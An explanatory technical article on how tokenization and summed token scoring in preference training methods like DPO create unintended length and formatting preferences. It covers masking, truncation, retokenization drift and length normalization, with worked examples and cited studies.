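# How Tokenization and Sequence Scoring Create Unintended Preferences in Preference Training

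## What preference training scores

Preference training comes late in a language model's development, when the model can already predict text and usually follow instructions. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, have people or other models mark the better answer in each pair, and train the model to favour answers like the marked ones.

Many preference training methods compare two answers by splitting each into small units called tokens, adding up a value for each token, and comparing the totals. An answer's total can depend on its quality, but also on its number of tokens, which varies with its length, language, markup and the way the software split it. Training can therefore give a model unintended preferences, such as for long or bulleted answers.

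### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model reads and predicts text one token at a time. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a byte, and a tokenizer is the fixed procedure that splits text into tokens. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) gives the example "tiktoken is great!", which one of the company's tokenizers splits into six tokens, `t|ik|token| is| great|!`, with each space attached to the word after it. A newer one also produces six, but splits the first word as `t|ikt|oken`. An English token averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word, by the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them*. The average can be quite different in other languages. A nine-character Japanese birthday greeting takes 14 tokens in OpenAI's older tokenizers, 9 in a later one and 8 in the newest of the four that the Tiktoken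 guide compares. A token count therefore depends on both the text and the tokenizer.

These differences come from how developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary. One common procedure is byte-pair encoding, a compression technique that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted to text. It starts from single characters, counts every adjacent pair in the training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay split into several.

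At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of the prompt and the tokens before it. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, a model $\pi$ gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The last of these is usually an end token, a special token that the model emits to stop. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25 make an answer with probability 0.05. Over several hundred tokens the product becomes too small for a computer to store accurately, so software takes logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

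$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Each term in this sum is the log of a probability, so it is at most zero. Adding a token therefore either lowers the total or leaves it unchanged.

### From a pair of answers to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen ($y_w$, for "winner") and the other rejected ($y_l$). To learn from such pairs, a method needs a rule that connects comparisons to scores. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of a rater preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores:

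$$P(\text{first answer preferred}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the first and second answers and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A gap of zero means even odds, a gap of 1 means that raters pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

The older way to use this rule is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, to score chosen answers higher than rejected ones. They then train the language model itself, called the policy, to write answers that earn a high reward. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training, and a constant $\beta$ sets the strength of that penalty. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement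 Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models that the usual version must hold in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and one that estimates future reward.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the fact that the RLHF objective has a known best solution. For any reward $r$, the ideal policy is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward:

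$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could possibly give, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big].$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, both answers in a pair share the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so the term cancels. What remains depends on nothing but the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, and the frozen reference. The score that DPO assigns to an answer is called its implicit reward:

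$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

It measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began, on a logarithmic scale. The chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score is the margin, and the DPO loss, averaged over all the pairs, shrinks as the margin grows:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l).$$

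Each training step makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected answer less probable. The step is larger when the current margin ranks the rejected answer above the chosen one.

Since the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, the implicit reward is one too:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

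*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) also derives this loss, but treats each token as a separate decision. In this version, the chosen answer's sum runs over $N$ tokens and the rejected answer's over $M$, and the two counts can differ. The label applies to the answer as a whole and doesn't show which tokens made it better. DPO has to infer this during training, and the result changes along the way. In a run that *Se-DPO* (2026) tracks, the tokens with the largest terms at earlier checkpoints overlap only partly with those at the end.

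### Two answers, two rankings

Suppose the prompt is "Is the museum open today?" and the answers are "Yes." and "It opens at noon." Counting the end token, a typical tokenizer splits the first into 3 tokens and the second into 6. Suppose the policy gives the tokens of "Yes." log-probabilities of −1.0, −0.8 and −1.2, which total −3.0, and those of "It opens at noon." −0.6, −0.5, −0.7, −0.6, −0.8 and −0.4, which total −3.6. The reference model's totals for the same answers are −3.9 and −4.8. A summed score adds the tokens' values, and an averaged score divides that sum by the number of tokens.

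| Score | "Yes." (3 tokens) | "It opens at noon." (6 tokens) | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | −3.0 | −3.6 | "Yes." |
| Averaged log-probability | −1.0 | −0.6 | "It opens at noon." |
| Summed log-ratio to the reference | +0.9 | +1.2 | "It opens at noon." |
| Averaged log-ratio to the reference | +0.3 | +0.2 | "Yes." |

Averaging reverses the ranking in both halves of the table, favoring the longer answer for log-probabilities and the shorter one for log-ratios. A sum of log-probabilities penalizes the longer answer because every term is negative. The log-ratios here are positive because training has made both answers more probable, so summing them favors the longer answer, which has more terms. If training had made both answers less probable, the extra terms would have lowered the longer answer's score.

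DPO uses the summed log-ratio. If the raters chose "Yes." and $\beta$ is 0.1, the margin is 0.09 − 0.12 = −0.03, and DPO treats the pair as wrongly ranked by the policy. With the same labels, probabilities and $\beta$, averaging the log-ratios gives a margin of +0.01, and the pair counts as correctly ranked. Developers who average generally need a larger $\beta$, because averages are much smaller than sums. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a recent language model, averages the log-ratios and sets $\beta$ to 5, on the ground that a summed gap between answers of unequal length partly reflects length.

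Disagreement between scores is common in real training data too. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that models they had trained with DPO gave the chosen answer the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs, roughly what chance would produce. The scores differ in both averaging and the use of a reference model, so length accounts for an unknown part of the mismatch.

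### Length normalization before preference training

The problem first appeared in machine translation. Translation systems of the 2010s used beam search, which keeps several candidate translations as it goes and returns the one with the highest total log-probability. As *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) explains, each further word adds a negative number, so the search favours short output. Google's engineers first divided the total by the length and later by the length raised to a power, usually between 0.6 and 0.7. In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Murray and Chiang (2018) tested the uncorrected sum by widening the search in a Russian–English system from 10 candidates to 1,000. The system's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, fell from 24.9 to 3.7, and 37.3% of the translations were empty because stopping at once had become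 the most probable output. Dividing by length raised the score to 25.3. This averaging became the most widely used correction because it has no setting to tune, according to *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018), but it did not fix the underlying problem. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019) reports that an exact search for the translation with the best average score produced about the right lengths, but worse translations than an ordinary beam search with 10 candidates.

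Multiple-choice tests of language models also sum token log-probabilities and sometimes correct for length. A common method picks the option with the highest log-probability given the question, which is often the shortest option, as *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) points out. The GPT-3 paper of 2020 divided by the number of tokens on some tasks, and *Surface Form Competition* (2021) already described this practice as standard. Others divide by bytes or characters, so that the divisor doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Researchers are still studying which rule to use. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared scoring rules on 26 small models in four languages to see which tracked the models' progress most reliably. Dividing by characters did best in every language except Spanish, though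 it won only 55% of the head-to-head comparisons.

In translation and multiple-choice tests, the error consistently favored shorter text. DPO's log-ratios can be positive or negative, and people have mostly complained that models trained with DPO write too much.

### Label bias and scoring artifacts

An unintended preference can come from label bias, a systematic tendency among the people or models that label the pairs to favor a feature unrelated to quality. Raters may favor long answers, confident answers or neat formatting even where these add nothing, and a model trained on their choices learns to favor them too. (Murray and Chiang use "label bias" for an unrelated flaw in models that generate text word by word.) A scoring artifact, by contrast, is a preference that comes from how the software tokenizes and scores the answers. If the labels stay fixed and the preference changes when a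 developer switches from sums to averages, or from one tokenizer to another, at least part of it is an artifact.

Label bias and artifacts are both misalignment in a modest, literal sense, because the model has acquired a preference that nobody meant to teach. Label bias at least partly reflects what raters chose, whereas an artifact may reflect a preference that no rater expressed. A preference for longer answers isn't always a fault. Longer answers sometimes contain more useful content, and raters who choose them for that reason are judging quality.

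Bias in the labels and bias from summing token scores are hard to separate in practice because they often favor the same answers. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured answer lengths in two standard preference datasets. Chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for rejected ones in a set of assistant dialogues, and 37.9 against 35.2 in a set of summaries. Models trained on these pairs with DPO wrote answers about twice as long. That increase is much larger than the 5 to 8% gap in the data, but summing may not be the cause, because optimization can exaggerate a small bias without it. RLHF with a separate reward model, which gives each answer a single score instead of a sum over tokens, also produces far more extra length than the labels contain.

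Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that the sum in DPO creates a length preference of its own, in addition to any that comes from the labels. The sum does follow correctly from DPO's derivation. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the implicit reward can represent any reward function up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. With unlimited pairs and complete training, it should therefore settle at the raters' own scores, whatever the lengths of the answers. Actual training stops well short of that, and until then the number of terms in each sum affects the size of the margin and how strongly each pair changes the model.

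The distinction matters most when someone tries to fix the problem. Lu and colleagues' remedy, SamPO, scores an equal number of randomly sampled tokens from each answer, which evens out the sums but doesn't change the labels. *BA-DPO* (2026) tests it on MultiPref, a dataset whose annotators share a preference for longer answers. Plain DPO lengthened a small model's answers by 96 tokens and a larger model's by 68. With SamPO, these increases were 38% and 7% larger.

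## Preparing the pairs: which tokens enter the score

Preference datasets usually contain text, but DPO adds up values for tokens, so training software has to convert each conversation. It wraps the conversation in markers, splits it into tokens, cuts it to a maximum length and selects which tokens count as the answer. Each step can change a pair's margin, and sometimes the margin's sign, even though the text and the label stay the same.

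### The chat template and the start of the answer

A chat template is a short program that turns a conversation into one string, with markers that show where each message begins and ends and who wrote it. In an example from Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026), Qwen2.5's template turns the question "What's 2+2?" and the answer "4." into 40 tokens. The model generates only three of these: "4", the full stop and the end token. The other 37 come from a default system message, the question, the role markers, and a newline that the template adds after the end token.

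Only the three generated tokens belong in the score, because the model doesn't produce the others when it answers. Including the final newline makes little difference to a sum. It affects an average more, because it raises the divisor from 3 to 4 for this answer but only from 300 to 301 for a 300-token answer.

Prompt tokens behave similarly. Both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, so if the software wrongly includes the prompt in a summed score, its total $A$ appears on both sides of the margin and cancels. Averages don't allow this. With $P$ prompt tokens, answers of $N$ and $M$ tokens, and answer totals $S_w$ and $S_l$, the difference becomes

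$$\frac{A + S_w}{P + N} - \frac{A + S_l}{P + M},$$

and $A$ drops out only if the answers are equally long. A long prompt also shrinks the difference, since it dominates both averages.

The opposite mistake is to leave the answer out of the score. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a case from supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The template for Qwen3.5 lacks the markers that a popular training library uses to find the assistant's tokens. Some versions of the library stop with an error. Others return a mask of zeros, which excludes every token, and training continues with a plausible-looking loss. In DPO, an empty mask would give both answers a score of zero and hold the loss at $\log 2$, about 0.693. DPO normally starts at this value, so the warning sign is a loss that never moves from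 it. Verma recommends an automatic check that every mask has the same length as its token sequence and contains at least one answer token. The template must also match the one used after release, or the model may produce output that the serving software cannot parse.

Developers can tokenize the prompt and answer together or separately. Tokenizing them together gives the standard split of the finished text, but a merge can cross the boundary and leave one token that belongs to both. Tokenizing them separately keeps the boundary exact and matches how the model is used, since it starts from an already tokenized prompt. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often the choice matters at a similar boundary, where a calculator's result enters a worked solution. The tokens differed at 19 of 8,564 boundaries, each time because an equals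 sign merged with a decimal point or minus sign after it. Chat templates make such mismatches rarer by separating messages with special markers that never merge with their neighbors. Software can easily detect the error by checking whether the two answers in a pair have different prompt tokens.

### Whether the end token counts

Without the end token, the sum gives the probability that the model's answer begins with a certain text, so the score for "Yes." includes the probability of every longer answer that starts the same way. DPO's derivation uses probabilities of complete answers, so in theory the score should include the end token.

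Reward models benefit from an explicit end token too. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) reports that preference models improved when every text ended with a special token, where the model gave its score. It suggests this helped because the last few words can reverse the meaning of a text, and because without the token the model has to predict whether the text continues. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes a reward model that learned to score only at the end token, which left the reward undefined for answers without one. The workaround gave all such answers a fixed reward of −1, which also discouraged long answers.

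A reward model only takes the end token as input, whereas DPO also changes the probability that the policy will produce it. The chat format of Meta's Llama 3 models has header tokens, which give the source and destination of each message, and termination tokens, which end it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when these tokens counted in the DPO loss, models could repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. Meta's engineers therefore masked them in both answers, so the tokens stayed in the text but added nothing to the score.

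Meta hypothesizes that tokens common to both answers create a conflict, because DPO trains the model to make them more probable in the chosen answer and less probable in the rejected one. A model could do both, since the end token follows different text in each answer, but the same parameters produce both probabilities and the contexts are often alike, so changing one probability tends to move the other in the same direction. If the net effect is to lower the end token's probability, the model has trouble stopping; if it is to raise it, the model stops too soon. Meta published no comparison of training with and without the mask. It also added a second loss term, with a weight of 0.2, that raises the probability of chosen answers and helps preserve their formatting, so the success of the finished models can't be credited to masking alone.

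Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, measured the failure to stop in a Chinese-language model for therapy conversations with autistic children. They wanted the model to no longer agree with children's mistakes. After DPO, it gave the end token a much lower probability at the point where a reference answer ended. Its average answer grew from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens, and a measure of repeated phrases rose from 1.0% to 4.1%. Some of the added length may come from the preference labels, since chosen answers in the training data were longer than rejected ones, averaging 16 characters versus 13.

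When the end token is masked, the preference loss no longer directly trains the model on when to stop. Some methods keep the token and add a separate term to control it, as a later section describes. With either option, developers can compare the end token's probability at the end of held-out answers before and after training, as Lai and colleagues did.

### Cutting off long answers

Training software limits the length of each sequence to save memory, usually by dropping tokens from the end. In the earlier museum example, the answers were "Yes." (3 tokens) and "It opens at noon." (6 tokens). With a limit of 5 tokens per answer, the short answer stays whole and the longer one loses only its end token, so its text still looks complete. The policy gave that token a log-probability of −0.4. If the reference model gave it −0.9, the token contributed +0.5 to the longer answer's summed log-ratio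 before truncation. Suppose the raters chose "It opens at noon." and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| Length limit | Summed log-ratio, "Yes." | Summed log-ratio, "It opens at noon." | DPO margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.9 | +1.2 | +0.03 |
| 5 tokens | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.02 |

The limit turns a correctly ranked pair into a wrongly ranked one. It also leaves only one end token in the pair, in the rejected answer, and training will make that token less probable. If the raters had chosen "Yes.", training would instead have made the token more probable, with no end token in the other answer to offset the effect. In datasets where longer answers win more often, a limit tends to cut chosen answers more than rejected ones, so training on balance discourages stopping. The trained model may then keep generating until it reaches its generation limit. Developers can detect this before training by counting how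 many chosen and how many rejected answers lack an end token.

The remedies all have drawbacks:

- A higher limit takes more memory.
- Dropping pairs that exceed the limit keeps every score whole, but removes long answers from the data.
- Shortening the prompt keeps the answers whole, but removes context that the raters saw.
- Adding an end token at the cut can teach the model to stop in the middle of a sentence.

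Some researchers cut answers on purpose. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) trains reward models and DPO models on only the first tokens of each answer, on the theory that these carry most of the preference signal and later ones add noise. The DPO models can still write full answers. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026) cuts answers at random points to make training faster, and scores each one by the average over the remaining tokens. According to its analysis, this can shift the average margin, so the training objective differs somewhat from the one for whole answers.

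### Masking common words

If tokens common to both answers cause trouble, the end token is probably not the only one. In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) counted tokens in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons between assistant answers. They found that 69 token types (distinct entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary) made up 55.1% of all response tokens and 85.9% of the overlap between the chosen and rejected answers within pairs.

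Their method removes such tokens from the DPO score. It counts how often each type $v$ occurs in the first 4,000 training pairs, in chosen and rejected answers alike, and divides by the total to get a frequency $f(v)$. Each type then receives a fixed weight:

$$w(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } f(v) > 0.002 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The score is the usual sum of log-ratios with each term multiplied by its token's weight. Masked tokens stay in the text, so the model still uses them to predict later tokens. With the Llama 3 tokenizer and a dataset of model-written answers, the rule masks 50 token types, including "the", "and", commas, newlines and the asterisks that mark bold text. Saini and colleagues' published lists for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 also include an end token.

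To test whether frequent tokens carry any preference, researchers edited HH-RLHF answers in three ways and scored the originals and the edited versions with PairRM, an existing reward model. They then checked how often PairRM's ranking matched the human label.

| Text given to the reward model | Agreement with human labels | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Complete answers | 67.8% | 1.90 |
| Frequent tokens only | 51.7% | 0.09 |
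| Frequent tokens removed | 61.4% | 0.97 |
| Same number of random tokens removed | 56.7% | 0.60 |

PairRM did barely better than chance when given only the frequent tokens, and removing those tokens hurt its performance less than removing the same number at random. This is consistent with the idea that frequent tokens carry little information about preference. However, PairRM was given broken text in all three edited versions, and the masked training method never produces such text.

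Masking also improved the trained models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model judges answers, Saini and colleagues report the length-controlled win rate, the share of comparisons won after a statistical correction for answer length. Masking raised this rate from 49.7% with plain DPO to 52.8% for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, and from 50.4% to 53.1% for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. The gains were smaller on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, from 52.1% to 53.4% for the Qwen model and from 34.9% to 36.5% for the Llama model.

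The result depends heavily on the threshold. In the Llama model, masking about 25 types gave a 48.2% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and masking about 100 gave 42.7%, both worse than plain DPO. A control that masked 50 random types scored 50.2%, but most types are rare, so that mask affected few tokens. In a separate count with Qwen's tokenizer, it took about 21,000 random types on average to cover as many tokens as 52 frequent ones, and Saini and colleagues report no model trained with such a mask. Removing over a third of the terms also tends to shrink the margin, much as a smaller $\beta$ would. For plain DPO, they selected the smallest $\beta$ they tried, 0.01, so an even smaller one might have produced some of the same gain.

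Lai and colleagues argue against masking shared tokens completely. Their training pairs differ by small edits, such as replacing praise for a wrong answer with a repeat of the question. Their method gives shared tokens half weight and edited tokens double weight, but only in the rejected answer. They compared it with a version that gives shared tokens no weight in either answer. On 182 test conversations judged by GPT-4.1, 92.3% of replies didn't go along with the child's mistake or change of subject under their method, compared with 87.9% under the other version. Their explanation is that shared tokens keep the model's language from drifting.

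| Weight on shared tokens | Answers reweighted | Replies that passed, of 182 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain DPO) | None | 158 (86.8%) |
| 0 | Both | 160 (87.9%) |
| 0.5 | Both | 164 (90.1%) |
| 0.5 | Rejected only | 168 (92.3%) |

Complete masking still passed two more conversations than plain DPO and produced far less repetition. The headline comparison also changes both the weight and the answers it applies to. When both versions reweight both answers, half weight passes only four more conversations than complete masking. The experiment therefore gives weak support for reducing the weight of shared tokens instead of removing them. It also tests a different kind of mask, since Lai and colleagues mask text the two answers share, while Saini and colleagues mask common tokens even where the answers differ.

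### One string, several tokenizations

So far each answer has had one sequence of tokens, but a tokenizer's vocabulary usually allows several. In Qwen2.5's vocabulary, "The" is a single token, and so are "T" and "he". The tokenizer always produces the single token when it reads this text. A model generating text can produce either version, and gives them different probabilities. The full probability of a string $s$ is the sum over every token sequence $t$ that decodes to it:

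$$\pi(s \mid x) = \sum_{t:\ \text{decode}(t) = s} \pi(t \mid x).$$

Preference training scores just one of these sequences, normally the tokenizer's own, and so understates the probability of the text. Adding up the probabilities of all of them, called marginalizing over tokenizations, takes too much computation to do exactly for long texts. The gap is usually small. In a 2023 study by Chirkova and colleagues, cited in a review by Dong and Qin, marginalizing improved the log-likelihood by less than half a percent in most cases. For an answer with a log-probability of −300, half a percent is 1.5. Only the part of this gap that differs between the policy and the reference model would enter the DPO score.

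A larger error can arise when software saves a model's output only as text and later tokenizes it again. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.3 and "T" followed by "he" a probability of 0.0018, but happens to generate the two-token version. If retokenizing the text produces "The", the log-probability at that point changes from −6.3 to −1.2. The token count falls by one, which also changes the average, and every later token now follows a slightly different sequence. The reference model's score shifts too, though not necessarily by the same amount.

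Dong and Qin measured how much this affects training in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the model's answers, for example against the solution to a math problem. They computed a training update twice for a small model learning addition, once with the original tokens and once with one token in each answer (about one in 25) split in two. The difference between the two updates was 0.56 times as large as the difference between updates from two different batches of answers.

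Real pipelines rarely change that many tokens. When Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded the output of four models, the highest rate was for a small Qwen2.5 model on math problems, where 5.2% of answers changed. For the other three models, at most 0.4% of answers changed, and no setting changed more than 0.08% of tokens. They also trained 18 pairs of models on fixed sets of answers, splitting a tenth of the tokens for one model in each pair. The model with the original tokens scored higher in 14 pairs. Its average lead in accuracy was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so even this heavy splitting had no clear effect on average accuracy.

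They also proved that, in a simplified model, no reweighting of the tokens, including length normalization, can remove the dependence on tokenization. Suppose the only possible strings are aa, ab, ba and bb, and training makes ab more probable. If each string is a single token, all four share one set of probabilities, and the training step changes the ratio between ba and bb unless they were equally probable. If each character is a token, the model has a separate set of probabilities for what follows b. Training on ab doesn't change that set, so the ratio between ba and bb stays the same. The proof gives each tokenization its own table of probabilities, whereas a neural network shares parameters across contexts, so the result suggests but doesn't establish that length normalization has the same limit in practice.

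### Retokenization drift

Developers of AI agents, which call tools and work over many steps, ran into this mismatch because their software usually passes text between the model and the tools. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, a 2025 post from the makers of a widely used program for running language models and a Microsoft project called Agent Lightning, gave it a name and listed three causes:

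- A model may generate a word as "H" and "AVING", while the tokenizer splits the same text into "HAV" and "ING".
- Software may read a tool request and write it out again with different spacing, or correct an error that the model made.
- The programs that generate answers and those that train on them may use different chat templates.

The second and third causes can change the text as well as the tokens. In small tests by Dong and Qin, reapplying a chat template preserved the text in only two of six cases, and rewriting a tool request preserved it in none of nine. A trainer may then reward a corrected request that the model never produced and fail to correct the model's actual error.

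The usual fix is to save the token IDs when the model generates them instead of recreating them from text. vLLM added an option to return them, and the agent-training systems *Polar* (2026) and *ProRL Agent* (2026) train on the original tokens. The chat template must still keep earlier tokens unchanged when a tool's result arrives. Hugging Face tested templates from 19 model families, and only Qwen3's failed. It removed an empty reasoning block from the previous message, and a one-line change fixed the problem.

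Saved tokens can also create a mismatch. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Lightning v1.0* that the agent's software may retokenize the conversation before the next step, so the model writes its next answer after the altered tokens. Restoring the original tokens for training would then score that answer after a prompt the model never saw. Their system joins two steps into one training example only when the tokens match exactly. Otherwise, it starts a new example, which repeats some computation.

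The same drift can occur in preference pairs whenever the model being trained, or a close relative, wrote the answers. For example, much of Llama 3's preference data came from Meta's own recent models. Saving the original tokens with the text avoids the problem as long as the tokenizer stays the same. Answers written by people, or by models with a different tokenizer, have no original tokens that the policy could use, so the natural choice is the standard split from the policy's tokenizer.

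## How length enters a summed score

After the software has fixed which tokens count, DPO adds up their log-ratios, so the total depends on both the size of these ratios and their number. If an answer has $n$ tokens with an average log-ratio of $a$, its implicit reward is

$$\hat r_\theta = \beta\, n\, a.$$

Drift, a change that most tokens share, therefore adds up in proportion to the token count. If training makes every token about 1% more probable, the log-ratios sum to about 1 for a 100-token answer and about 4 for a 400-token answer.

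Suppose the chosen answer has $n_w$ tokens averaging $a_w$ and the rejected answer has $n_l$ tokens averaging $a_l$. A little algebra splits the margin into two parts:

$$m = \beta\,(n_w a_w - n_l a_l) = \beta\,\big[\,\bar n\,(a_w - a_l) + \bar a\,(n_w - n_l)\,\big],$$

where $\bar n$ is the mean of the two token counts and $\bar a$ the mean of the two averages. The first part compares the answers token for token. The second multiplies the length gap by the drift that the answers have in common, and it disappears if they are equally long.

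In the museum example, "Yes." has 3 tokens averaging +0.3, and "It opens at noon." has 6 averaging +0.2. With "Yes." as the chosen answer, the first part is 4.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 and the second is 0.25 × (−3) = −0.75. They sum to −0.30, which gives the margin of −0.03 found earlier. The chosen answer has the higher average per token, but the length part is large enough to make the sum negative.

### The first training step

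DPO's scores start with no length preference. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is zero. The margin is then zero for every pair, regardless of the answers' lengths.

Length does affect the first update. The reference model contributes nothing to the gradient, the direction in which training changes the model's parameters. For one pair, the gradient of the loss is

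$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n_w} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t}) - \sum_{t=1}^{n_l} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t})\right],$$

leaving out the text that each token follows. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is one half for every pair at the start, and the longer answer has more terms in its sum. Meng and colleagues conclude from this formula that long answers can dominate DPO training.

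How much the summed gradient grows with an answer's length depends on how closely the token gradients align. For text that the model itself generated, the token gradients average to zero and partly cancel, so the size of their sum grows roughly with the square root of the length, and an answer four times as long has about twice the effect. If the text differs consistently from the model's own writing, such as by being more formal, the gradients have a shared component, and that part of the sum grows in proportion to length.

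A larger update doesn't by itself make a model write more, but raising the probability of any other token at some position leaves less for the end token there. In each pair, the chosen answer contributes $n_w - 1$ pushes toward continuing, and the rejected answer contributes $n_l - 1$ pushes the other way. The average net push toward continuing therefore equals the average length gap between chosen and rejected answers, which is 3.9 per pair in the assistant dialogues that Park and colleagues measured and 2.7 in their summaries. If the average lengths were equal, the pushes would cancel. This count is only approximate because real pushes differ in strength, but it suggests that at the first step the sum passes on a length preference already in the labels.

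### When extra tokens help and when they hurt

Once training starts, the average log-ratio is no longer zero. Extra tokens raise a score if the average is positive and lower it if the average is negative. Suppose the chosen answer's average log-ratio is 0.01 above the rejected answer's, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The margins then depend on the shared drift as follows.

| Shared drift per token ($\bar a$) | Margin, chosen 300 tokens and rejected 200 | Margin, chosen 200 tokens and rejected 300 |
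|---|---|---|
| +0.03 | +0.55 | −0.05 |
| 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.55 |

Lu and colleagues argue that DPO overestimates the reward when the chosen answer is longer and underestimates it when the chosen answer is shorter. The first row matches this, but in the last row, where both answers have become less probable, the errors are reversed.

They also argue that the overestimated pairs contribute more to training. A longer chosen answer does add more terms, but DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.37 for a margin of +0.55 and 0.51 for a margin of −0.05. The pair with the inflated margin therefore gets less weight. With positive drift, this partly offsets the advantage of long chosen answers as training goes on.

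The likely sign depends on who wrote the answers. If the policy wrote them, the expected sum of log-ratios is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, which is never negative:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right] = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \ge 0.$$

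The same inequality holds at each position, so each token the policy writes raises the score or leaves it unchanged on average. For answers written by the reference model, the expected sum is zero or negative. Many preference datasets contain answers from the reference model or a closely related one, and each added token in these answers can easily lower the score on average. Even chosen answers may become less probable, since DPO only requires the probability of rejected answers to fall further. Meng and colleagues suggest that this is one reason preference training often hurts performance on math problems.

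### Adding a constant to every token

DoLa, a method for making a model's answers more factual, shows the effect of a shared shift in model evaluation, without any preference training. It compares the predictions of the model's last layer with those of an earlier one and favors tokens whose probability rises from the earlier layer to the last. The DoLa paper reported large gains on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions.

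Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, found an error in how the developers had scored the options. DoLa produces logits, raw token scores that the softmax function normally converts into probabilities. The developers skipped this step and summed the raw scores as if they were log-probabilities. Unlike log-probabilities, these scores were all above zero, so options with more tokens tended to get higher totals, and the correct option was often the longest.

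DoLa's developers had reported that it raised the share of the total score going to correct options from 0.41 to 0.64 for the first 7-billion-parameter Llama model. With the softmax restored, the 0.64 fell to 0.52, so about half of the reported gain came from the scoring error.

Da Silva and colleagues then produced similar gains without DoLa. They shifted a model's ordinary logits so that none was negative, added 20 to each, and summed them over each option's tokens without applying a softmax. Adding a constant $c$ to every token's score adds $cn$ to the total score of an option with $n$ tokens. A softmax would have removed the constant, because its output depends only on differences between logits.

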